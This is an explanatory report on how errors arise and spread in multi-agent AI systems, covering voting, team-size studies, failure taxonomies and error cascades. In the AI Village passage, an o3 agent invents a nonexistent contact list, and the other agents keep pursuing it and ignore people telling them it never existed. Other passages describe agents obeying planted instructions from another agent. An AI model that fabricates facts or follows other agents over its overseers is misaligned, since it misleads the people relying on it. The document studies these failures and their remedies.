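Even with this success, the vote didn't beat GPT-5-mini alone, because two weaker models can outvote a better one. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, both would fail on about 4.3% of these requests (10% × 43%), or about three of the 70 runs, but they never both failed in the same run. Tunctürk and colleagues estimated that in use, the voting system would fail on between 3.6% and 6.2% of requests, and GPT-5-mini alone on between 0.1% and 3.6%.

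The sample of seven chemicals is too small to settle the comparison. All of Gemini's failures were on one chemical, and Qwen's were on three others. If each model's difficult chemicals were chosen at random, the two models would have none in common 57% of the time, so the lack of shared failures is weak evidence of independence. When the researchers counted chemicals instead of runs, the estimated ranges became much wider and overlapped heavily.

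Voting is more attractive when the shop doesn't know which model is best. A shop that happened to choose Qwen would have cut its failures on these chemicals from 43% to about 1% by adding the other two models.

Redundancy can also reveal problems without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled the wing flaps on the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used a backup procedure. In Swedish railway signalling, a disagreement between two programs turned the lights red.

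The shop could use two checkers and send any disagreement to a clerk. With the same 10% failure rate and 30% of failures shared, both checkers would be wrong on 3% + 0.97 × 0.072², or 3.5%, of requests. This is lower than the 4.4% for a vote among three checkers, but the clerk would have to review the 13% of requests on which the two checkers disagree and decide them all correctly.

### A million steps without an error

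Voting has worked best on jobs that split into many small, clear steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, and an agent that makes a mistake on 1% of moves would usually go wrong within about the first hundred.

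MAKER gives each move to new agents that see only the current position, the previous move and the overall strategy. The system keeps asking for answers until one is ahead of every other by k votes. Suppose a single answer is wrong with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same. The chance that the correct answer wins is then

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

Voting helps only if the correct answer is more likely than the wrong one, so p must be below one half. If p is 1% and the required lead k is three votes, voting picks the wrong move about once in a million moves, which still gives only a 34% chance of completing the puzzle without an error. A lead of four votes raises the chance to 99%. Even if p were 10%, a lead of eight would give a 98% chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a job a thousand times longer needs just a few more votes per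 step.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that was wrong on roughly one move in a thousand, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. The system discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because they were more often wrong. Without this precaution, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. The system made every move correctly, though one move needed 18 rounds before an answer led by three votes.

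The result depends on favourable conditions. The researchers supplied the strategy, the steps were known in advance, and the moves were about equally easy. A computer can also compare two moves exactly, which it can't do with two paragraphs of legal advice.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested similar voting on a puzzle in which some moves are much harder than others. The player must swap two rows of counters by sliding and jumping them. With 143 moves, voting raised the model o4-mini's success rate from 14% to 76%. With 168 moves, the success rate with voting was only 16%. On a few moves, the model was wrong more than half the time, so extra votes made the wrong answer more likely to win, as with the shop's tricky requests.

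Pushkin and Abbé raised success to 100% on the 143-move puzzle and 56% on the 168-move one by having the model plan several moves ahead whenever its first answers disagreed. Different models mostly struggled with different moves, so a vote among several models might also have helped.

### When one correct answer is enough

A majority vote can discard a correct answer that only a few agents find. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. A perfect judge choosing among the models' answers could have scored 98.4%.

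Even a perfect judge can't choose a correct answer if no agent has found one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) calls the share of questions that every model gets wrong β. Any system that chooses among the models' answers is right at most 1 − β of the time. On a set of 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could exceed 94.8% accuracy. The correlations between pairs of models implied a shared failure rate of only about 2%. Pairwise correlations can therefore underestimate how often all the models fail together.

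If a reliable check exists, more agents can help even when each one usually fails. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. The proof shows that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity, where they break down, in finite time. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

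Suppose 10,000 agents work separately on a problem, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a proof. A majority vote would almost certainly fail, but there is an 86% chance that at least one agent succeeds, and the computer can check the proofs to identify a correct one. This calculation doesn't exactly fit agents that share partial results, as a large team might, but they benefit from the check in the same way.

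The checker has to be much more accurate than the agents. In the same example, about two agents would find a correct proof. If the checker accepted one wrong proof in a thousand, it would also accept about ten wrong ones, so five out of six accepted proofs would be wrong. Adding agents wouldn't improve that ratio. Lean is extremely unlikely to accept a wrong proof, though people still have to confirm that the statement it checked is the one they wanted to prove.

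Reid and colleagues observe that agents work well in software engineering because programs can test the output and errors show up quickly. They struggle more in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to assess the work. The shop's refunds fall in between. A simple program can check that a refund doesn't exceed the price of the order, which would catch the £400 payment for a £40 kettle, but it can't check whether the kettle arrived broken.

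## What happens to error rates in experiments that add agents?

Extra agents can spread errors or outvote them, so the shop can't tell from theory alone whether three agents will make fewer mistakes than one. Researchers test this by giving the same tasks to one agent and to a team while changing as little else as possible. The largest such study, by Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT, compares architectures.

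### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each combining a model, an architecture and a benchmark. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. The six benchmarks cover financial analysis, web research, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repairs and command-line tasks. Every configuration had the same instructions and tools. A team usually had three agents, plus an orchestrator in the centralised architecture.

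The table gives average results for the four benchmarks in the first version of the study. The last three columns show how much a team's success rate differed from the single agent's, as a percentage of the single agent's rate.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Independent team | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
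| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Minecraft planning | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −41% |

Across all four benchmarks, teams did 3.5% worse than single agents on average, but the results varied too much for that average to be useful.

The financial questions split easily into parts. One agent can look up a company's revenue while others work on its costs and its competitors, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. The execution traces (records of what each agent wrote and did) suggest that the agents gave one another useful information. Kim and colleagues estimated how uncertain the outcome was before and after the agents communicated. In successful runs on these questions, communication removed 1.4 bits of uncertainty on average, reducing the variance to about a seventh of its earlier value. In failed runs, it removed only 0.4 bits.

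Minecraft planning is much harder to divide among agents. To make a wooden pickaxe, a player turns logs into planks, turns some of the planks into sticks, and then combines planks and sticks. Each step changes the materials left for the next, so an agent that takes over halfway needs an exact account of the inventory. In these runs, how much the agents' messages reduced uncertainty had almost no relation to success.

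Communication also left teams with fewer tokens to work out each step. Kim and colleagues gave every configuration about 4,800 tokens per attempt. Single agents took 7 turns on average and hybrid teams took 44, so a single agent had about 670 tokens per turn and a hybrid team had about 110.

The budgets may not have matched as closely as this implies. Single agents and centralised teams succeeded about equally often overall, but Kim and colleagues report that single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens. If so, the teams used about three times as many tokens. The extra computing could then explain some of their advantage on financial questions, and it would make their poor results in Minecraft look even worse.

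Kim and colleagues also scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1 and suggested that teams stop helping above about 0.40. But financial analysis scored 0.407 and Minecraft planning 0.419, so the score can't explain why teams did so well on the first and so badly on the second. A better explanation is whether each step in the task depends on the last.

### The 17-fold figure

In a January 2026 Google blog post, Kim and colleagues reported that independent agents "amplified errors by 17.2x", compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. People often quote the larger number, and readers can easily take it to mean 17 times as many failures.

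That reading is impossible because single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks across the first four benchmarks, so even a team that failed every time would have failed only 1.9 times as often. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, or 1.18 times as often as single agents. Centralised teams failed on 53.7% and decentralised teams on 52.3%, almost the same as single agents.

The revised preprint separates two measures that the first version treated as one. The 17.2 figure comes from a trace-level measure, which is based on errors in the record of the agents' work and ranges from 4.4 to 17.2 across the four architectures. The other measure is the ratio of failed tasks, which Kim and colleagues put at about 1.1 to 1.3, though their published success rates imply slightly lower ratios, between 1.0 and 1.2. The two measures can differ widely because an agent can make many wrong steps on a task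 it would have failed anyway.

Kim and colleagues also counted factual errors. Independent teams made 4.6% more than single agents, while the other architectures made 22.7% fewer on average. A centralised team could therefore "amplify" errors 4.4 times by one measure and reduce them by another. Independent teams did worst on all three measures, probably because their collecting step didn't compare the agents' answers, so these results don't show how a majority vote would have done.

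The ratio of failed tasks is the useful number for the shop. If one agent gets 5% of refunds wrong, a ratio of 1.18 would raise that to 5.9%, and a ratio of 17.2 would raise it to 86%.

### What the final version kept

The December 2025 preprint covered 180 configurations and gave an equation for predicting a team's performance from its model, task and architecture. Kim and colleagues called it "the first universal equation for agentic systems". It explained 51% of the variation in success rates among configurations they had held back to test it.

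Adding the software and command-line benchmarks lowered the figure to 37%, or 41% with a different measure of the model's ability. Most of that doesn't come from how the agents coordinated, since the equation still explained 36% without any measures of coordination.

The original preprint also reported that using a team hurts performance most on tasks with many tools. This effect became much less certain when Kim and colleagues stopped treating configurations on the same benchmark as independent. Every configuration on a benchmark has the same number of tools, so the 260 configurations provide only six data points on the question. The link between a single agent's success rate and the benefit of a team held up better.

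The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* under a new title, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) call their main result "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". The abstract omits the 17.2-fold figure but keeps the claim that the equation picks the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations. In a test reported in the preprint, the equation picked the hybrid architecture for all three newer models doing web research, but another architecture did better each time.

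### Strong agents gain less from company

According to the selection rule, extra agents are unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A simple model shows why there might be a threshold. Suppose a team completes a fifth of the tasks a single agent would fail, but fails a fifth of those the single agent would complete, for example because of a bad handoff. If the single agent succeeds on 30 tasks out of 100, the team gains 14 and loses 6, so it completes 38. If the single agent succeeds on 80, the team gains 4 and loses 16, so it completes 68.

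In this model, a team helps only if the single agent's success rate is below r/(r + s), where r is the share of the agent's failures that the team corrects and s is the share of its successes that the team turns into failures. The threshold is 50% when r and s are equal, so a threshold of 45% means that s is slightly larger than r. A team with a good checker would have a higher threshold, so there's no reason to expect 45% for every team.

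Kim and colleagues report that the rule was right 94% of the time on the software and command-line benchmarks. Comparing each single agent with the best of its four teams in their published results gives the same figure, with the rule right in 17 of 18 cases. This comparison favors teams, because the best of four scores is likely to include some luck.

The results are more uneven when every team is compared separately. When the single agent succeeded at least 45% of the time, 35 of 36 teams did no better. When it succeeded less than 45% of the time, only 23 of 36 teams beat it. The rule is therefore much better at predicting when a team won't help than when it will. Each score is also based on only 20 tasks. An agent that can solve half of such tasks will solve eight or fewer out of 20 about a quarter of the time, and an equally good team would then seem better.

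Newer models mostly fit the pattern. In web research, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 45% of tasks alone and 48% with its best team. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports the best test on recent models. Agents were asked to build whole programs from a description, and a main agent decided how many subagents to start, up to 20. Unlike Kim's team, Lyu and colleagues didn't hold the single agent and the agent with subagents to the same fixed budget. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests that the program passed by only 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. A single agent did at least as well for the same money.

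Gains were much larger on some hard tasks. In one, rebuilding a database tool, a single agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 53% of the hidden tests. Adding subagents cut this to 23%, even though the single agent's 47% pass rate was already slightly above the 45% threshold. That threshold refers to whole tasks, so it may not apply directly to the share of tests passed. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, the single agent failed 12% of the tests, and adding subagents lowered this by two points.

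Much of the earlier gain came from extra checking. The single GPT-5.6 agent had stopped as soon as its own checks passed. When Lyu and colleagues added one sentence telling it to try the original program first and compare the results, its failure rate on the database tool fell to 25%, at a fraction of the cost of subagents. Even without that sentence, GPT-6.1 Sol worked longer before stopping.

Subagents also start with an empty context, which seems to help on very long tasks. Lyu and colleagues ran agents on three hard tasks for up to 20 hours of agent time. Single agents kept making small changes to the same code with little improvement, and restarting them in a fresh session gave faster early progress on all three tasks. This fits Zhao's finding that models make more mistakes on the same steps when those steps belong to a longer task. Developers could get some of this benefit by restarting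 one agent instead of adding more.

### Changing only the number of agents

Most of these experiments compare one agent with a small team. Kim and colleagues also varied the number of agents from one to nine for two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven agents and worse with more. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams peaked with fewer agents, and centralised teams gained little beyond five agents.

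These results don't fit the limit of three or four agents that Kim and colleagues proposed in the same preprint. They based that limit on a formula in which the number of turns grows as (n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of agents. Going from three agents to nine would multiply the turns by 5.6, so a fixed budget would soon run out. But they fitted the formula to teams of up to four agents, and it may not hold for larger teams.

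In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested teams of up to 100 agents. They used the openly available model Qwen3.8-27B on tasks that a program could score, such as writing faster code or formal proofs. The agents in a team had no manager and shared notes on a forum. On all four tasks where they tried very large teams, a single team of 100 scored lower than a single team of 64. On two of those tasks, the team of 100 also scored lower than the best of 100 agents working alone.

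When the same 100 agents were divided into ten separate teams of ten and the program chose the best team's result, they beat the single large team by 8% to 30% on the four tasks. They also beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks.

The reason is partly statistical. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts scores about μ + σa on average, where a depends only on N. The value of a is 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for 100. It is 0 for one attempt, so one large team, which makes only one attempt, gains nothing from this effect. On a task that involved classifying points in a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 79.0 + 1.54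 × 8.5 = 92.1.

Sharing notes also helped. On the same task, a team of ten scored 79.0 on average, while the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1. Adding a manager to assign the work made the teams worse, although centralised teams had done best on Kim's financial questions. A manager may be more useful when a job has obvious parts than when agents are looking for a good idea. These findings would not carry over easily to refunds, because a program can check refunds only in part.

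Other studies also find that moderate growth can help. In *Evolve as a Team*, a 2026 study of teams that recruit their own members, a team of six had a pass rate 3.6 points higher than a team of two and cost about 30% more. The comparison favours the larger team, though, because the researchers developed the team with six members and then removed four. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use instead of errors. For a cinema booking website, tokens per agent fell as the team grew to six or seven agents, then rose.

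Communication may grow more slowly than Brooks's count of pairs suggests. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), two coding agents sent each other about three messages each, or six in total. Eight agents sent about 71 in total, an average of 1.27 in each direction between each pair. They would have sent 168 at the two-agent rate. Much of the growth came from an opening round in which the agents introduced themselves and divided the work.

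### When agents edit the same files

Coding agents that work at the same time can also overwrite or contradict one another's changes. In an example from *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026), a manager divided a project among two, four or eight agents. With eight, it assigned several to different functions in the same file, which made conflicts more likely. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes the same problem. In its experiments, allowing more agents raised the cost of 16 projects from $199 to $429 but didn't shorten the total time of about 13 hours.

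If n agents rewrite one file at once, the first change goes in and the other n − 1 conflict with it. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) found this pattern in a scripted test with up to 32 agents. Conflict warnings didn't help because they arrived after the agents had made their changes. A planner that prevented agents from editing the file at the same time eliminated the conflicts. The test didn't measure how much the planner slowed the work or how well live agents would follow its plan.

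Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a less controlled version of this problem, in which researchers told groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. To add work to the game, an agent submitted a proposed change, which then had to be merged into the main version.

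As the groups grew from 10 agents to 80, the agents merged a smaller share of the changes they proposed. The share fell most steeply for the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few were merged. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes by rarely working on the same files. Anthropic measured this overlap as the average share of each file that other agents had written, giving more weight to files where the agent had done more of its own work. Suppose an agent writes 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 lines in another. Other agents wrote 10% of the first file and 90% of the second, so the agent's score is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 18%. The typical agent on either model had a low score. Only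 Sonnet 5 agents shared files relatively often and still merged most of their changes.

Avoiding shared files is a reasonable way to prevent conflicts, and human teams do it too, but it doesn't ensure that the parts work well together. Every group, whichever model it used, produced a bad game with a confusing interface and a pace that didn't suit human players. Assigning the agents roles, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference. The share of merged changes therefore measures how well agents avoid conflicts, and product quality needs a separate test.

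### Searching for software flaws

Agents need to coordinate less when one agent's mistake doesn't affect another's work. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. These agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which reported flaws were real and new. For comparison, other agents searched assigned parts of the code without communicating.

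Using Mythos Preview, the cooperating agents found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. The cooperating agents used about four times as many tokens (27 million compared with 6.5 million), so they found roughly three times as many flaws per token. But the separate agents had to search within the core code, and about half of the flaws the cooperating agents found were outside it. Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient within the core code.

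The advantage may therefore have come mostly from the freedom to search where flaws were easiest to find. The cooperating agents also built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw, which could matter more in longer projects. They still missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, so the two methods together uncovered 275 flaws.

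## How does one agent's error spread, and what stops it?

The shop's agents are more exposed to one another's mistakes than agents that search for security flaws are, because the checker relies on what the reader found and the payer relies on both.

### A wrong refund, step by step

Suppose the customer with the broken kettle has bought two kettles from the shop this year, one for £40 and one for £65. The customer asks for a refund but doesn't say which kettle broke. The reader finds both orders, picks the newer one, and tells the checker: "Broken kettle, £65, refund requested." This message doesn't mention the other order, so the checker can't tell that the reader was guessing.

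The checker looks up the £65 order, sees that it is recent enough for a refund, and approves the refund. The payer sends £65. A final check confirms with the payment company that the transfer went through, and the system closes the case as a success. The broken kettle was the £40 one, so the customer has received £25 too much and may never complain.

This is a *cascade*, an error that later agents accept and build on. The checker and the payer did their jobs correctly. The reader could have prevented the failure by asking the customer which kettle broke, and the checker could have prevented it by asking how the reader had chosen the order. The final check could have compared the payment with the customer's message, but it tested only whether the money had moved.

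### Where failures begin

The best-known catalogue of such mistakes is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems that wrote software, solved mathematics problems or did general office and web tasks. The measured systems failed on 41% to 87% of tasks.

Six experts first studied 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and kept adding types of mistake until they found no new ones in further traces. The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 types of mistake in three groups. The percentages in the table are shares of all the mistakes found, not shares of runs.

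| Group | Share of mistakes | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%), ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Coordination between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 24% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

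The wrong refund combines a failure to ask for clarification, an incomplete check, and withheld information. Withholding information made up less than 1% of the mistakes, but in two of the software-writing systems it appeared almost only in runs that failed. Poor checks were common even in runs that succeeded, since a poor check does no harm when the work is already right.

Three annotators tested whether people could apply the 14 types consistently by labelling traces separately, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions. After three rounds of five traces each, they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is how often two people agree and c is how often they would agree by chance. If chance would produce 80% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.88 would mean they agreed 97.6% of the time.

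That is strong agreement, but it comes from 15 traces and annotators who had spent about ten hours settling their differences. OpenAI's model o1 labelled the full collection. When checked against the experts' labels, it found 77% of the mistakes they had marked, and 17% of those it reported were ones they had not marked, so the percentages in the table are approximate.

### What better checks gained

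One of the systems, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. In one run, it wrote a chess program that passed review because the code compiled. Nobody had tested the program against the rules of chess, and it was unusable. ChatDev's final check had the same weakness as the review.

Cemri and colleagues tried two changes to ChatDev. Clearer role descriptions, which stopped junior agents from ending discussions early, raised its success rate from 25.0% to 34.4%. The rate rose to 40.6% when ChatDev had to keep revising each program until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it satisfied every review.

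The second gain, 15.6 percentage points, came from a test of only 32 tasks. ChatDev went from 8 successes to 13, and chance could explain some of that. The cause of the gain is also unclear, because the main text attributes it to a new check against the overall goal of the task, while the appendix attributes it to the redesigned workflow.

In another test, on 200 school mathematics problems, a clearer prompt with a section on verification raised accuracy by about five points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A separate verifier agent did about as well with GPT-4o but gave no significant gain with GPT-4. Telling existing agents to check their work may therefore be worth trying before adding another agent.

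These models are all old now, so MAST is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a guide to how often it happens today. *MAS-FIRE*, a later study described in Meiklejohn's *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026), deliberately introduced 15 kinds of fault into systems running on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. When the researchers told one agent to accept another's instructions unconditionally, GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. Meiklejohn attributes this to GPT-5 being better at following instructions, including bad ones. Systems that worked through their steps in order, without revisiting them, were very vulnerable to faults, while those that went back over earlier work scored between 79% and 91%.

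### How far a planted error travels

Researchers can follow an error more closely if they plant it themselves. Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents repeated the notice or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks they tested, every agent eventually did, even in systems that had a reviewer. The error moved along chains one agent at a time, but in centralised systems it reached the workers as soon as the orchestrator accepted it.

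This was close to a worst case, because developers build agents to follow instructions. When Xie and colleagues inserted false claims as ordinary messages, the claims rarely reached the final output. The main exception was a chain of agents solving logic and calculation problems, where they reached it 47% of the time. False claims that looked like company policy reached the final output far more often. Whether an agent accepts a claim therefore depends heavily on how much authority the claim seems to have.

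How far an error spreads also depends on which agent makes it. In two centralised frameworks, the infection rate was 100% when the error began with the orchestrator, but 10% and 16% when it began with a worker. A worker's error had to get past the orchestrator to reach the other workers.

Yu and colleagues measured how a planted error affects final answers by running the same questions with and without it. Each question required facts from several Wikipedia articles. When every agent received the error, average accuracy across six workflows fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points, probably because the other agents still had correct evidence.

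An error that every agent received reduced accuracy much more in some workflows than in others. With one model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% when all the agents could communicate, but only from 34% to 28% when agents revised their work after feedback.

Yu and colleagues use a model called REPA to predict an error's effect on the final output. REPA estimates how much of a change in each agent's input shows up in that agent's output, then combines these estimates along the paths between agents.

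Suppose the checker passes on 80% of an error in the reader's message, and the payer passes on half of what it gets from the checker. This path carries 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the error. If the payer also reads the original message and passes on 30% of the error directly, the total is 70%. The real model does this calculation for four kinds of error at once and allows one kind to turn into another.

REPA's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a simpler model that left out the path between the planted error and the final output. REPA was better at ranking situations by risk than at predicting the exact size of an effect. All three models in the main tests came from the Qwen family, so the results may not carry over to other model families.

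### When later agents correct an error

Passing work from one agent to the next can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents that wrote on ten subjects, such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each agent after the first received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The researchers split the answers into claims and scored each claim from 0 (well supported by the evidence) to 1 (unsupported). In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last.

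They also tracked what happened to claims from one agent to the next:

| What the next agent did | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected a false claim | 35.2% |
| Made a false claim weaker | 19.4% |
| Kept a false claim | 21.3% |
| Made a false claim worse | 7.3% |
| Deleted a claim | 11.4% |
| Distorted or removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| Changed a claim in some other way | 1.6% |

Later agents corrected errors much more often than they amplified them, but they also removed or distorted some true claims. Partly as a result, factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9% over three agents. A single agent with access to relevant documents was more accurate than the chain, at about 80%, but it scored worse on unsupported claims.

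The improvement seems to have come partly from the choice of model and partly from the chance to revise earlier answers. In the main runs, GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and Llama 3 third, because Llama's overall score and the average score of the third agents are identical to six decimal places. Llama also made the fewest unsupported claims. When Jamshidi and colleagues changed the order, chains ending with GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33, which was worse than the 0.27 for chains ending with Llama but better than GPT-5.3's 0.42 when it went first.

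These agents were well placed to catch mistakes because they could see the original question and already knew something about DNA and the Roman Empire. The shop's checker can't work out from general knowledge which kettle broke. It can catch the reader's error only if it has information that conflicts with the guess, such as the customer's message and the list of both orders.

One remedy is therefore to send the original request with every handoff, so that the final check can test whether the payment matches what the customer wanted. In this case, the request alone wouldn't be enough to tell whether the payment was right, but it would show that the customer never said which kettle broke.

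### Structured handoffs

Even if the checker receives the message, it still has to notice what is missing. A structured handoff requires the sender to fill in a form. The shop's form could ask for the order number, how the reader identified the order, which other orders might fit, and what remains unknown. If the reader lists a second kettle, the software can stop the case and ask the customer.

Cemri and colleagues give an example where a form with required fields might have helped. An agent that operated a phone app knew that usernames had to follow a certain format but didn't tell the supervising agent. The supervisor didn't ask, and the system repeatedly failed to log in. A required field for the username format would have made the omission obvious.

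A standard format is not enough if it leaves out important facts. Agents in these systems misunderstood one another even though they used the same framework and wrote in ordinary language. Cemri and colleagues conclude that agents are poor at working out what other agents need to know. They recommend standardised communication but didn't measure how much it helps, so the evidence for structured handoffs is mainly examples like this one.

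A form can also make a guess look more reliable. If the reader has to enter an order number and can't enter "unknown", it may guess and enter the number for the £65 order. The form should let an agent leave a question open, and the next agent shouldn't be able to proceed until someone has answered it.

### The contact list that never existed

In 2025, an experiment called AI Village gave a group of agents their own computers, a group chat and internet access. The agents decided to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. According to the *Season 2 Recap* by AI Digest, which ran the experiment, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 then invented a mailing list of 93 people.

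The o3 agent told another agent, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, to look up the 93-person contact list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one whose name described it as an export of the list. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, even though people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. An agent running on Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk.

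The agents also falsely believed that they had lost responses to their sign-up form. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* quotes a staff member who told them that one agent had probably invented this and "then you all recorded it to your memory". With the mailing list, several agents' notes and a convincingly named file seemed to confirm one another, but all of them came from a single invention by o3.

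Memory makes this kind of error hard to remove. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that agents often catch such mistakes within a session by checking the log of their actions. But after several rounds of summarising, only the conclusion remains, and the next agent accepts it as fact.

The remedy is to record where each fact came from and whether anyone has checked it. A note reading "93 contacts, according to o3, nobody has seen the list" would have given the other agents a reason to doubt the number. The record should also distinguish between repeating a claim and confirming it, because four agents that copy a statement from one another provide no more evidence than the first agent did.

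These models are now old, and AI Digest describes o3 as unusually prone to inventing things. The agents still held the event, and 23 people attended. They were also inconsistent about what they remembered. While they searched for a list that didn't exist, they ignored a real picture that one agent had emailed to all the others for use in the story.

### Agreement that comes from conformity

The agents' shared belief in the mailing list was a *false consensus*, meaning agreement on a wrong answer. Agents that work separately can also reach a false consensus if they run on similar models with the same weaknesses. Another cause is conformity, where agents agree because they have seen one another's answers.

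Suppose five policy checkers are each right about 70% of difficult refunds. If they answer separately and their errors are independent, all five are right 16.8% of the time (0.7⁵) and all five are wrong 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). So when all five agree, they are right 98.6% of the time.

Now suppose they answer in turn. The first two give their own opinions, and if those two agree, the other three follow them. The first two are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so a unanimous answer is now right only 84% of the time (49/58). The shop still sees five votes, but the last three add no information.

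The shop can reduce this problem by having each checker record an answer and its reasons before seeing the others' answers. They can still discuss the case and change their minds. If the first answers were three to two and the final vote is unanimous, the shop can look at why some checkers switched. A new fact from the customer's file would be a good reason to switch, while seeing that most of the others disagreed would be a weak one.

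The 98.6% figure is a best case, because checkers that answer separately can still make the same mistakes.

### A source that lies and a fact that only one agent knows

Anthropic tested two opposite problems, trusting a bad source and ignoring a good one. In the first test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based only on reports from four scripted scouts, each covering part of the situation. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any source might be unreliable.

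The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Anthropic compared the agent with two simple rules, one that trusts every report and one that ignores the lying scout once two other scouts have contradicted it. Accuracy fell as the scout lied more often, but newer models generally coped better. In the route test, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

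In the second test, four agents discussed a decision about hiring, investment or buying property, then voted for one of two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option. Other facts, each known to only one agent, showed that the alternative was better. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly.

Groups running on Mythos 5 voted for the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. The shared facts misled these groups, and discussion didn't correct them often enough. Anthropic notes that groups of people have the same problem. People either don't mention what only they know, or stop pressing the point once everyone else seems to agree.

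The agents might also receive the important fact and fail to use it. Meiklejohn describes *Silo-Bench*, a 2026 study of 1,620 experiments in which agents had to combine information spread among them. They usually exchanged the right information but failed to work out the correct answer from it.

Having agents answer first wouldn't solve the hidden-fact problem, because most of each agent's information may favor the wrong option from the start. It might be better to ask each agent what it knows that the others may not, before any of them states a preference. The shop's reader would then have to mention the second kettle before the checkers began to agree about the first.

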